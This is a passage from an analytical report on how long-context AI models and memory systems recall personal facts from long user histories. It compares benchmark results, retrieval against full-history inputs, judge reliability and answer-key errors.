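GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, fills the input with a list of one-way connections between randomly named points, and the model must carry out an operation on this network. In the breadth-first version, it starts at one point and names every point it reaches after a given number of steps. For example, if the connections are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→A, two steps from A lead to D and E. In a million-token input, the relevant connections can be anywhere in the list, and the model must find all the ones leaving A before it knows what to look for next.

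The score, F1, penalises both missing points and wrong ones. With *p* as the share of the model's points that are right and *r* as the share of the right points that it named,

F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*)

Suppose the right answer has four points and the model gives three, two of which are correct. Then precision (*p*) is 2/3, recall (*r*) is 1/2, and F1 is 0.57.

For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported 79.4% on the GraphWalks breadth-first task with a million-token context, up from 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that recent models can use text from all over a very long input, not just accept it. But at every step in GraphWalks, the name the model is looking for appears letter for letter in the list, so the task doesn't test whether a model can find and use something like an allergy mentioned in a draft email to a colleague. Opus 4.8 scored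 41.4% on BEAM's million-token conversations. The two scales differ, but a buyer who saw only the GraphWalks figure would have formed a different impression of the model's memory.

MRCR, where the model has to reproduce one of several replies to the same request, is closer to a chat. As Mai and Attia explain, the model's answer has to begin with a random string of characters that the question supplies. An answer without that string scores zero. Otherwise a program compares the answer with the original and calculates

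similarity = 2*M*/*T*

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* the total number of characters in the two texts. If both texts have 1,000 characters and 800 of them match, the score is 0.8.

In MRCR, the model has to tell apart several passages that fit the request equally well, using only their order. This makes it a demanding test of handling competing statements, and in this respect a better guide to personal memory than a test with a single hidden needle. However, the model is told what to look for and doesn't have to infer anything about the user.

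A long-context test may also use only part of a model's window. Mai and Attia's public ranking, HELM Long Context, covers ten models with windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. For each of its five tasks, they used 100 inputs of at most 128,000 tokens, counting each run of text between spaces as one token. That is about 170,000 tokens by the usual measure, or under 2% of a 10-million-token window. The ranking compares the models fairly at one length, but it doesn't test claims about larger windows. Mai and Attia also listed the long-context results that developers had already published, and found none for Amazon's Nova Premier, which has a million-token window.

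Anthropic's recent reports have moved to a coding test, ProgramBench. It is the only test under "Long context" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild source code that behaves the same way, without using the internet or decompilation tools. Anthropic counted only 166 of the 200 tasks, because the original programs failed too many of their own tests on the other 34. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%.

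Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding, since the work can fill the whole million-token window and resembles what customers do. It is much weaker evidence of how well a model remembers a user's facts. The average includes runs that use far less than the full window, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls as the window fills. The window also mostly contains the model's own work and the output of its tools. A model that forgets a detail of a program can often test the program again, but it can't recover the contents of a user's old email that way.

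Marketing can also make it hard to distinguish one long input from one long job. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 can keep its focus over "millions of tokens" when a task runs for a long time, and that notes it writes for itself make its results better. The model's window holds one million tokens, so a job of several million must run across more than one window, with notes or summaries carrying information between them. The claim may well be true, but it is about managing a task with notes, and is little evidence of whether the model can find one sentence in a full window.

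### The window in a chat app

The advertised window is usually what programmers get when they send requests to the model directly. Chat apps set their own limits on how much of the past to include, and these may well be lower. The app's instructions and any uploaded files also take up space.

Companies can save money by sending the model less history. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a question sent with a million tokens of history costs about $8 before any charge for the answer. Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for cached text, which the system has kept from an earlier request. The discount would cut the price of a repeated question to about 16 cents, but only while the cache lasts, and a user who returns a week later would probably trigger the full price again. The company that runs the model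 pays less than these customer prices, but its cost still grows with the length of the history.

An app can save that money by dropping the oldest messages, summarising them, or keeping a short list of facts about the user. Each method can lose the mention of the peanut allergy before the model reads the snack request. ChatGPT's memory feature lost facts this way when Wu and colleagues tested it in 2024.

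Users can get some idea of what an app keeps by mentioning an unusual fact, continuing the same conversation for a long time, and then asking about the fact. If the reply leaves it out, the test doesn't show whether the software dropped the message or the model failed to use it. Developers could answer that question by stating how much of a conversation the app sends to the model and what happens to the rest.

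## Whether a selected part of the history beats the whole

An app that drops most of a user's history before calling the model saves money and may get better answers, because the model has less text to search. Testers check this by asking one model the same questions twice, once with the whole history and once with a few passages picked by a retrieval system. If the model does better with the passages, the long input was causing some of its mistakes. If it does no better, either its mistakes have another cause or the retrieval system missed the evidence.

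The search could easily miss the evidence for the train ride question, because a request for a snack has little in common with an email about a team dinner. Without that email, the model would suggest trail mix, even if it is good at reading emails.

Three scores separate the two kinds of loss. Let *E* be a model's score with only the evidence, *F* its score with the full history, and *R* its score with the retrieved passages. Then

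*R* − *F* = (*E* − *F*) − (*E* − *R*)

The long input lowers the score by *E* − *F*, and the search lowers it by *E* − *R*. Selecting passages gives a higher score than using the whole history when the search lowers the score by less. If the two methods tie, both losses may be small or both may be large.

### A gap of 56 points

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (October 2026) reports the widest gap. In its test, an embedding model picked the ten messages in each history most similar to the question, and the answering model received them in their original wording. On LongMemEval-S, it answered 78.0% of the questions with those ten messages and 22.2% with the full history.

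The answering model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model from July 2025 that replies without reasoning first. It could take 138,000 tokens in this set-up, enough for most of these histories, but the researchers capped each history at 100,000 tokens to leave room for the question and answer. They dropped the oldest text from longer histories and don't say how many were affected. The histories average about 115,000 tokens, so the cap probably removed around a tenth of most of them.

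The test places its evidence at random, so a cut of that size would remove the evidence for about a tenth of the questions that depend on a single session. About a quarter of the questions that depend on three sessions would lose at least one of them. Even if the model got every question that lost evidence wrong, the cut would explain only part of a 56-point gap.

Qwen3-30B's full-history score is also suspiciously low. In the tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model with far fewer parameters, scored 58.6% with the full history, and models with no history scored 9% to 18%. Qwen3-30B therefore gained almost nothing from 100,000 tokens of history. The researchers who tested it tried eight answering models with selected text but only Qwen3-30B with the full history, so the size of the gap may well be specific to that model or to how they ran it.

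On BEAM's shortest conversations, the model scored 77.7% with only the evidence, 56.2% with retrieved messages and 24.4% with the full conversation. Compared with the evidence alone, the full conversation lowered the score by 53 points, including any loss from text the cap removed, and retrieval lowered it by about 22. Retrieval did much better than the full conversation here, but it still lost more than a quarter of the evidence-only score.

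### The same questions with no gap

*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) reports the same comparison on LongMemEval-S, with almost no difference between the two methods. The paper tests a memory system of the same name, made by Yadav's company, that searches by meaning and by keyword and passes the model up to 24,000 tokens of original text, with dates and speakers attached. The answering model, Qwen 3.8 27B, ran on a local machine and reasoned at length before replying. It answered 463 of the 500 questions correctly with the selected text, which averaged 23,300 tokens, and 464 with the full history, which averaged 108,600.

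Despite the tie, the model got 20 questions right only with the selected text and 21 right only with the full history. Repeating an identical request changed about 2% of the verdicts, so chance explains some of these 41 differences but probably not most. The model seems to have missed a few answers because of the search and about as many because of the long input.

Yadav's first full-history run cut the oldest sessions from 35 histories, so Yadav ran those again with a larger window. The model got 33 of the 35 right with the oldest sessions missing and 31 with the complete histories. MemStrata's design drew on earlier tests with the same questions, which may have raised its score slightly, but that could not have raised the full-history score to 92.8%.

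The two studies' scores differ by 15 points with selected text and by 71 with the full history, so the answering model seems to matter most when it has to read everything. Reasoning before the reply probably explains much of this. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, a November comparison of memory systems, tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched off. It scored 51.0% on LongMemEval with the history in its window and 73.2% with the best memory system. The same model had scored 84.0% in tests by He and colleagues, with the full history and a low reasoning setting.

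Those two studies used different prompts, and for 28 of the 500 questions, the text that Goel and colleagues put in the context window contained none of the evidence. Neither difference seems large enough to explain 33 points. An assistant that replies instantly is therefore likely to gain more from a good search than one that reasons first.

### When the model gets only the end of the history

Goel and colleagues compared four memory systems with simply putting the history itself into the model's context window. The table gives the share of questions GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about ten long generated dialogues. STALE, described earlier, is a test of outdated facts.

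| Test | History in the window | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| STALE | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| BEAM 100K | 50.8% | 61.3% |
| BEAM 500K | 31.4% | 58.7% |
| BEAM 1M | 29.9% | 59.7% |

The paper concludes that putting the history in the window falls behind as histories grow. But the software returned only the most recent messages that fit a fixed budget, and the model's input averaged about 122,000 tokens on both of the longer BEAM sets. The model therefore received roughly the last quarter of the conversation at 500,000 tokens and the last eighth at a million. These two rows mostly measure the effect of missing the early messages, as the Qwen-Planner-Agent results did for models with small budgets, and are weak evidence of how well a model reads a million tokens.

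The shortest BEAM conversations nearly fit the budget. On these, two of the four memory systems, Mem0 and Letta, scored within a point of the model with the history in its window. The best system, HippoRAG, scored about ten points higher than that model. HippoRAG returns whole sessions in their original wording, while Mem0 stores short extracted facts.

Using the whole history gave better results than using a selected part on LoCoMo, but worse results on LongMemEval. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the inputs averaged 98,000 and 127,000 tokens, respectively. LoCoMo has no unrelated sessions, and its judge accepted any answer that included one correct item from a list or a date within two weeks of the correct one. Both would help a model that finds roughly the right place in a long text.

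The whole history probably did better on STALE because a search for one fact can miss the message about the change that made that fact out of date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much larger gap on the same test.

### Histories too short to need a search

In the memory test from *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, July 2026), a program first invents a timeline of facts about a fictional user, with the dates between which each fact holds. A language model then writes chats and emails that contain those facts, and the questions and answers come directly from the timeline. Most memory tests instead generate conversations first and then write questions about them. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 275 questions about 14 fictional users, answering each question three times.

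The model got 97.9% right with the full history and 96.8% with the best memory system, a difference that could be chance. With no history it got 15.2%. Spencer also tested the model with only the most recent messages, about 1,800 tokens, as much as the best memory system passed on. It got 73.0%, so a good selection of old and new text helped far more than the same amount of recent text.

Another set of histories covers nine weeks for each of six users. At nine weeks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the best memory system scored 93.2% and the full history 88.9%. The order reversed when DeepSeek V3.2 judged the same answers, with 272 of 324 right for the full history and 260 for the memory system, so neither method clearly won.

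These histories contain only about 2,800 to 5,200 tokens, so results on them are not evidence about histories of 100,000 tokens. They do show that the app can simply send the whole history for a new user or someone who writes little.

### A better search changes the result

The outcome also depends on the search method. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, replacing an older embedding model with a newer one raised the score on LongMemEval-S from 63.2% to 78.0%. The 78.0% came from searching single messages. Searching pairs made of a message and its reply, with the same newer model, gave 63.8%.

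Yadav tried simpler searches with the same limit of 24,000 tokens. Keyword search alone gave 425 right answers and embedding search alone gave 451, compared with 463 for the full system. Keyword search gave 39 fewer right answers than the full history, so testing only that method would have suggested that selecting passages harms the model.

A longer history makes the search harder even if the model reads no more text. Yadav ran the same 500 questions on the M version of LongMemEval, where each history is 1.5 million tokens long. The selected text was again limited to 24,000 tokens, so its share of the history fell from about 22% to 1.6%.

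| Question type | Questions | Right, S version | Right, M version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, said by the user | 70 | 66 | 67 |
| One session, said by the assistant | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| One session, user's preference | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| Updated fact | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| Several sessions | 133 | 117 | 102 |
| Dates and times | 133 | 124 | 110 |
| **All** | **500** | **463** | **427** |

There was no loss on questions about a plain fact from one session. The losses were mainly on questions that combine several sessions or depend on dates, as we would expect if the search sometimes misses a passage. If the search finds each needed passage 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all the passages for a question that needs four only 81% of the time.

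The score on preference questions, the kind most like the train ride question, fell from 26 to 21 out of 30. With so few questions that could be chance, but it would fit the earlier finding that search works poorly when the fact does not resemble the request. BEAM's preference questions don't help settle this, because GPT-5.6 Luna passed about 80% of them in the HEAMS tests with no history.

Letting the model search more than once is one way to deal with scattered evidence. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, which keeps the complete history in a log outside the context window. The model writes short programs that search the log by keyword, open the original messages, and filter or add up what they find. Only what a program prints enters the window. A program could therefore calculate running totals, which a search for similar messages cannot do.

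Using Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll scored 94.8% on LongMemEval-S and 73.1% on BEAM's 10-million-token conversations. Models that received only the last tenth of those conversations scored around 20%. Scroll's main search matches keywords, which did worst in Yadav's tests, so the gain probably comes from letting the model reword searches and follow up on what it finds.

### What notes leave out

Many memory systems have a language model write notes about the user in advance, then search and pass on those notes instead of the original messages. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* tested six systems of this kind, and none beat a plain search of the original messages on either test. The best scored 64.0% on LongMemEval-S, against 78.0% for the plain search.

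On BEAM, the researchers also gave the answering model exactly the notes that came from the right messages, so that the search could not fail. With notes from MemoryBank and A-Mem, the model then did about as well as it did with the original messages, where it scored 77.7%. With notes from the other four systems, it scored between 55.0% and 68.5%, evidently because those systems had lost part of the evidence when writing the notes, which no later search could recover.

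Spencer found a loss of this kind relevant to the peanut example. A system had filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and when the user later caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold.

Notes can still help a weak model. The smallest model in the October study, Qwen3-1.7B, did better on LongMemEval-S with the best notes than with the original messages. The small model that Jiang and colleagues trained did best with 2,000 tokens of its own notes.

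### Tokens per question

The table gives the average number of tokens the model handled per question. In the October study, "Selected" is the plain search of single messages with the newer embedding model. That search scored 56.0% on BEAM, compared with 56.2% with the older embedding model. In the other studies, "Selected" is the best memory system. The last column is the selected score minus the full-history score.

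| Study and test | Full history | Selected | Gain from selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, LongMemEval-S | 95,700 | 1,800 | +55.8 points |
| *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, BEAM 100K | 96,300 | 3,900 | +31.6 |
| Goel and colleagues, LongMemEval-S | 127,300 | 4,200 | +22.2 |
| Goel and colleagues, LoCoMo | 97,900 | 9,500 | −4.5 |
| Goel and colleagues, STALE | 238,000 | 6,700 | −13.3 |
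| Yadav, LongMemEval-S | 108,600 | 23,300 | −0.2 |
| Spencer, short histories of 14 users | 2,800–5,200 | 1,800 | −1.1 |

Yadav's figures count only the evidence, while the first five rows also count the model's answer. The STALE figure is high, probably because the three questions about each history shared one conversation, so each question added the history to the context window again.

Selecting part of a long history cut the tokens by a factor of 5 to 53. For GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, Goel and colleagues put the price of one question at 2.6 cents with the whole history in the context window and 0.09 cents with the best memory system. If the history stayed at that length, someone who sends 25 messages a week would pay about $33 a year with the whole history and a little over $1 with the memory system.

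Those figures leave out the tokens and time needed to build the memory. In the October study, the system that used the fewest tokens needed about 114,000 to take notes on one LongMemEval history, slightly more than reading it once, so it would save tokens from the second question on. A-Mem used the most, 2.7 million tokens, and took three and a half hours per history. It would start saving tokens only after about 34 questions. The plain search of original messages used no tokens in advance, because it needed no language model until the user asked something.

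## Whether the scores can be trusted

In Yadav's comparison, selected text produced 463 right answers and the full history produced 464, with a language model grading all the answers. A gap that small, and some larger ones, can come from the grader, the answer key or the question format as easily as from the model under test.

### When the judge changes

Testers use model judges because word matching fails on free-text answers. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) gives an example from LoCoMo. The reference answer to a question about doctor's appointments is "2", and a reply that correctly said there were two and named both doctors scored 7.7 out of 100 for word overlap.

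Model judges mostly agree with people on short factual answers. For *EverMemOS* (2026), five people rated each of 50 answers from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and GPT-4o-mini's grades matched theirs more than 98% of the time. In *EvalMem* (2026), the judge matched human labels on 116 of 120 answers. The other four were borderline, such as a long reply that gave the right value next to an outdated one. Agreement is lower on ordinary conversation. Behnam and colleagues had a judge mark replies to real messages on a three-point scale, and its mark matched a human reader's 77.4% of the time. When they differed, the judge was usually harsher.

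Even 97% agreement leaves about 15 disputed grades in a test of 500 questions, enough to reorder the leading systems. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, checked this on LongMemEval with his own memory system, which passes selected sessions to an answering model. With Claude Opus 5 as that model, the system got 479 questions right in one run and 475 in the next. The best comparable published score was 478. When GPT-4o graded the first run's unchanged answers again, three grades changed and the total became 478.

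A different judge reversed the order of two answering models.

| Answering model | Right, GPT-4o as judge | Right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 479 | 469 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 474 | 471 |

The reversal comes entirely from the 30 abstention questions, where the right answer is that the user never mentioned the thing asked about. GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's replies to these, and Sonnet 5.5 accepted 20. Some of Opus's replies pointed out the false premise and then gave an answer anyway. Asked about a walnut allergy, for example, an assistant might reply that the user mentioned only peanuts and then list their allergy medicines. Judges can reasonably differ on whether that counts as declining to answer. Opus's replies were also about four times as long as Sol's, which gave Opus more chances to include the expected answer.

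Larger score gaps between systems mostly remain when the judge changes. *Where to Look and What to Use* graded the same LongMemEval answers with four judges. Its system led the next best by 8 to 10 points under all four, while the gap between second and third place ranged from 1 to 5 points. In *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026), a 5.1-point gain with GPT-4o as the judge fell to 3.6 points with a Qwen judge, which the paper counts as a tie. The two judges agreed on 97.3% of labels in a separate check.

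A faulty grader can shift every score at once. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* corrected two faults in the grader released with BEAM. The instructions to the judge left out the question, so it had to grade a reply without knowing what the user had asked. They also left it unclear whether to credit a reply stating that the conversation doesn't contain the requested information. That is the correct reply to one BEAM question in ten, so the second fault alone could lower a careful model's score by up to ten points. All the paper's runs used the corrected grader, so their scores can be compared fairly with each other but not with scores from the original grader.

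Published totals can mislead even when the grading is sound. Chanhnourack traced one claim of 481 correct answers on LongMemEval to a run on the evidence-only file, where each question comes with about two sessions instead of 40 to 60. The advertised scores for two other systems, 94.9% and 95.4%, give each question type equal weight, so the 30 preference questions count as much as the 133 that combine sessions. The two systems answered 93.6% and 93.2% of all questions correctly.

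### Faulty answers and faulty filler

In September 2025 Wu and colleagues replaced the LongMemEval data with a cleaned release. They removed history sessions that interfered with the right answers, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

One LongMemEval question asks how many different doctors the user has visited, and the answer is three. If a filler session written for some other purpose mentioned a trip to an eye specialist, a careful reader would answer four, and the judge would mark that wrong.

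This kind of error looks just like a loss caused by length. The evidence-only run doesn't include the stray session, so its score stays the same while the full-history score falls. Longer histories have more filler, so they have more room for such sessions. Bad filler may have caused part of the 26-point gap that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o in 2024, but only a rerun of the same model on both releases would show how much. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* treats scores on the cleaned release as not comparable with scores on the original. Some papers don't state which release they used.

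Chroma published another cleaned version, with ambiguous questions removed. According to its page on Hugging Face, Chroma also corrected the focused inputs so that each one contains everything needed for the answer. An incomplete focused input would lower the evidence-only score and hide a real loss caused by length.

Reference answers can be wrong too. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked 314 LoCoMo questions against the conversations and found 19 faulty reference answers, about 6%, with errors such as the wrong person or the wrong date. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate of 6.4% for LoCoMo and notes that some of its questions have no factual answer in the conversation. If 6% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 94% under strict grading. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.8% with the whole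 history in its context window, so LoCoMo may not be able to show much further improvement in strong models, although the judge in that run was lenient.

LongMemEval's answer key seems more accurate. Chanhnourack lists eight doubtful answers among the questions that one version of his system got wrong, and considers only one a clear defect. But when Yadav had the judge check each reference answer against the full history before grading, 12 more of the same responses passed.

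### Right answers without the history

A raw score includes credit for questions that a model can answer without reading anything about the user, and the share of such questions differs greatly between tests. With no history, models scored 9–18% on LongMemEval, 22% on PersonaMem-v2, 43–47% on LUCid and 56% on RealPref's multiple-choice questions.

A fairer measure is the share of the evidence's benefit that a model keeps when it has to read the full history:

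(*F* − *N*) / (*E* − *N*)

where *N* is the score with no history, *F* with the full history and *E* with only the evidence. On LongMemEval, GPT-5.6 Luna kept 88% of the benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 kept 68% on PersonaMem-v2, where it scored 54.4% with the full history. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost as high on LUCid, 51.4%, but kept only 17%. Most of its right answers were ones it would have given to anybody.

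Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. If a model gets 46 of 100 four-option questions right, the usual correction for guessing gives an estimate of only about 28 answered correctly without guessing. The other 18 correct answers would come from picking at random on the remaining 72 questions.

The corrected score depends on the assumption about guessing. If the model can always rule out one wrong option, it guesses among three, and a raw score of 46% means that it knew only 19% of the answers. A filter such as the one in PersonaMem-v2, which removes questions that models can answer without the history, has the opposite effect. With Hayashi and Shin's measured baseline of 21.7% instead of 25%, the same raw score means that the model knew about 31%. Testers should therefore measure the baseline with a no-history run instead of assuming it. The correction also increases chance errors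 by a third, so a 7-point margin on the raw score becomes more than 9 points on the corrected one.

Models can also get credit by luck when they write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-5-Chat scored about 46% on PersonaMem-v2 in both formats, but correcting for guessing lowers only the multiple-choice score. Either the open questions were easier for the model, or the judges credited some replies that suited the user by accident. On PrefEval, by contrast, Claude 3 Sonnet did far better when it picked an option than when it wrote its own reply.

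The train ride question is open-ended, since nobody gives the assistant a list of options that includes a nut-free snack. A test with written replies is therefore closer to the real risk for a user, provided that the tester also reports how often replies pass when the assistant has no history.

### Tests that models write, sit and grade

GPT-5 wrote nearly all of PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5-Chat graded its open-ended answers, and GPT-5 models were among those tested. People did more of the work on LongMemEval, but a language model still simulated its users.

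In *User as Code* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for seven systems and also graded them. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded the answers, the systems kept the same order, and scores fell by less than 2 points on LongMemEval and by 2 to 6 points on LoCoMo. Graders therefore seem to favour answers from related models only slightly on factual questions. The bias could be larger for advice, where grading depends more on taste.

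Changing the judge doesn't help if the history is unnatural. When a model invents a preference and writes hints about it, similar models will tend to recognise those hints. The hints may also be too obvious, or so faint that a reader has to guess what they mean, as with the pipe-smoker's pollen allergy. Tests built on real conversations avoid this problem, at least for the history.

### AlpsBench: 2,500 real chat histories

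*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 long dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The dialogues have 6 to 249 turns, and every user included had revealed at least one fact indirectly. DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts about each user, and GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions. Human annotators checked the facts and the questions.

When models had to list what a dialogue reveals about the user, all of them found more of the explicit facts than the implicit ones, which the user reveals in passing. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54% of the explicit facts and 47% of the implicit ones, while GPT-4.1-mini found 55% and 0.3%. The synthetic tests showed a gap in the same direction. In the dialogue test, weak models also missed almost all of the implicit facts.

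DeepSeek's lead on this task is hard to interpret because DeepSeek also drafted the reference facts and served as the judge. The judge agreed with human experts least often here, 73% of the time, compared with 96% when the task was to pick the relevant fact from a list.

That second task mixed one relevant fact with 100 to 1,000 facts drawn at random.

| Model or method | 100 other facts | 1,000 other facts |
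|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.1% | 77.0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 89.6% | 52.8% |

Unrelated material lowered the scores of weak models much more than those of strong models, which lost little, as in the tests with unrelated filler. Among 1,000 other facts, an embedding search found 49% of the relevant ones and a keyword search found 21%. The facts were short notes rather than raw chat, so these results are weak evidence of how well models read 100,000 tokens of conversation.

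AlpsBench also tested whether models can tell role-play from fact. For example, a user who once played a character with a peanut allergy shouldn't keep getting nut-free recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 84% of these cases correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 30%, and GPT-4.1-mini 26%. Adding any of seven memory systems to GPT-4.1-mini lowered its score. The low score on other people's preferences in PersonaMem-v2 suggests the same weakness.

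### RealCompanion: ten people over months

Behnam and colleagues released RealCompanion in October 2026, with histories that grew through daily use of a companion app. A model reworded every message to protect the users' identities, so the histories describe real events but not in the users' own words.

In their data, 404 test messages depended on something outside the recent conversation. A window of 128,000 tokens would contain everything needed for 45% of them, a window of 200,000 for 57%, and a window of a million for all of them. Two heavy users sent 336 of the 404 messages, so these shares describe people who talk to an assistant all day.

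Real messages also had less in common with the earlier messages they depended on than questions written for tests do. When a message depended on something much earlier, keyword search put a needed message among its first five results only 25% of the time. Giving the model ten messages from that search produced replies no better than giving it no earlier messages. So LUCid's finding that similarity is a poor guide to relevance does not come only from its selection rules.

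The largest difference from synthetic tests is in overuse, which a test cannot detect when nearly all its questions depend on the past. On 120 real messages that needed nothing earlier, the model used past details in 61% of its replies when it received ten search results labelled as memories, and in 51% when the same results had a neutral label and were in date order.

RealCompanion also shows how a faulty answer key can make length seem to lower scores. Three AI systems read each person's whole history and wrote a description of that person. The largest request, to GPT-5.6 Sol, was about 597,000 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' agreement with the reference description was 0.47 to 0.55 for the two longest histories and 0.65 to 0.86 for the other eight. The software that built the reference had cut its input at one stage to the first 14,000 characters, so the reference left out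 traits that the systems had found. Once the researchers dropped the affected categories, the correlation between length and score was close to zero. Scores for the two longest histories were still somewhat lower, a difference Behnam and colleagues call only suggestive.

An audit also found defects in 51.3% of their written questions, mainly because the rewording had changed details after a model wrote the questions. For example, a question might ask about a Tuesday when the reworded message had a Wednesday. Repairs cut the share to 28.8%, which is still too high for comparing systems with similar scores. The reference replies to real messages are more reliable, since a final check rejected only 7 of 1,533.

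### The controls to look for

Five runs distinguish between most of the explanations for a low score. The table shows which of these runs exist for each test of personal facts, whether from its creators or from later studies.

| Control | What it measures | Tests that have it |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Right answers from luck or common sense | LongMemEval, PersonaMem-v2, RealPref, LUCid, HorizonBench, BEAM, RealCompanion |
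| Evidence only | Errors that remain when there is nothing to search | LongMemEval, PersonaMem-v2, PrefEval, RealPref, LUCid, HorizonBench, BEAM, *MemOps*, RealCompanion |
| Full history | Performance when the model reads everything | All of the above except RealCompanion's chat messages, and AlpsBench |
| Same evidence at several lengths | The cost of added text | PrefEval, RealPref, LUCid, PersonaMem-v2 (two lengths), LongMemEval (two lengths) |
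| Neutral against competing filler, at equal length | Whether length or rival statements cause the loss | None |

*MemOps* comes closest to the last control, but it mixes both kinds of filler in one history. The cleanest comparisons, such as Liu's, which uses visible neutral text, use secret codes and encyclopedia passages instead of facts about a person.

LongMemEval already has the material for this missing run. Wu and colleagues published the unrelated chats and the sessions about users' own lives as separate filler files, along with a script that builds histories of any length. A tester could pad the same evidence to 115,000 tokens twice, once from each file, after checking that no filler session changes the right answer. The gap between the evidence-only score and the score with unrelated chats would then measure the effect of length, and any further drop with the personal sessions would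 measure the effect of rival statements.
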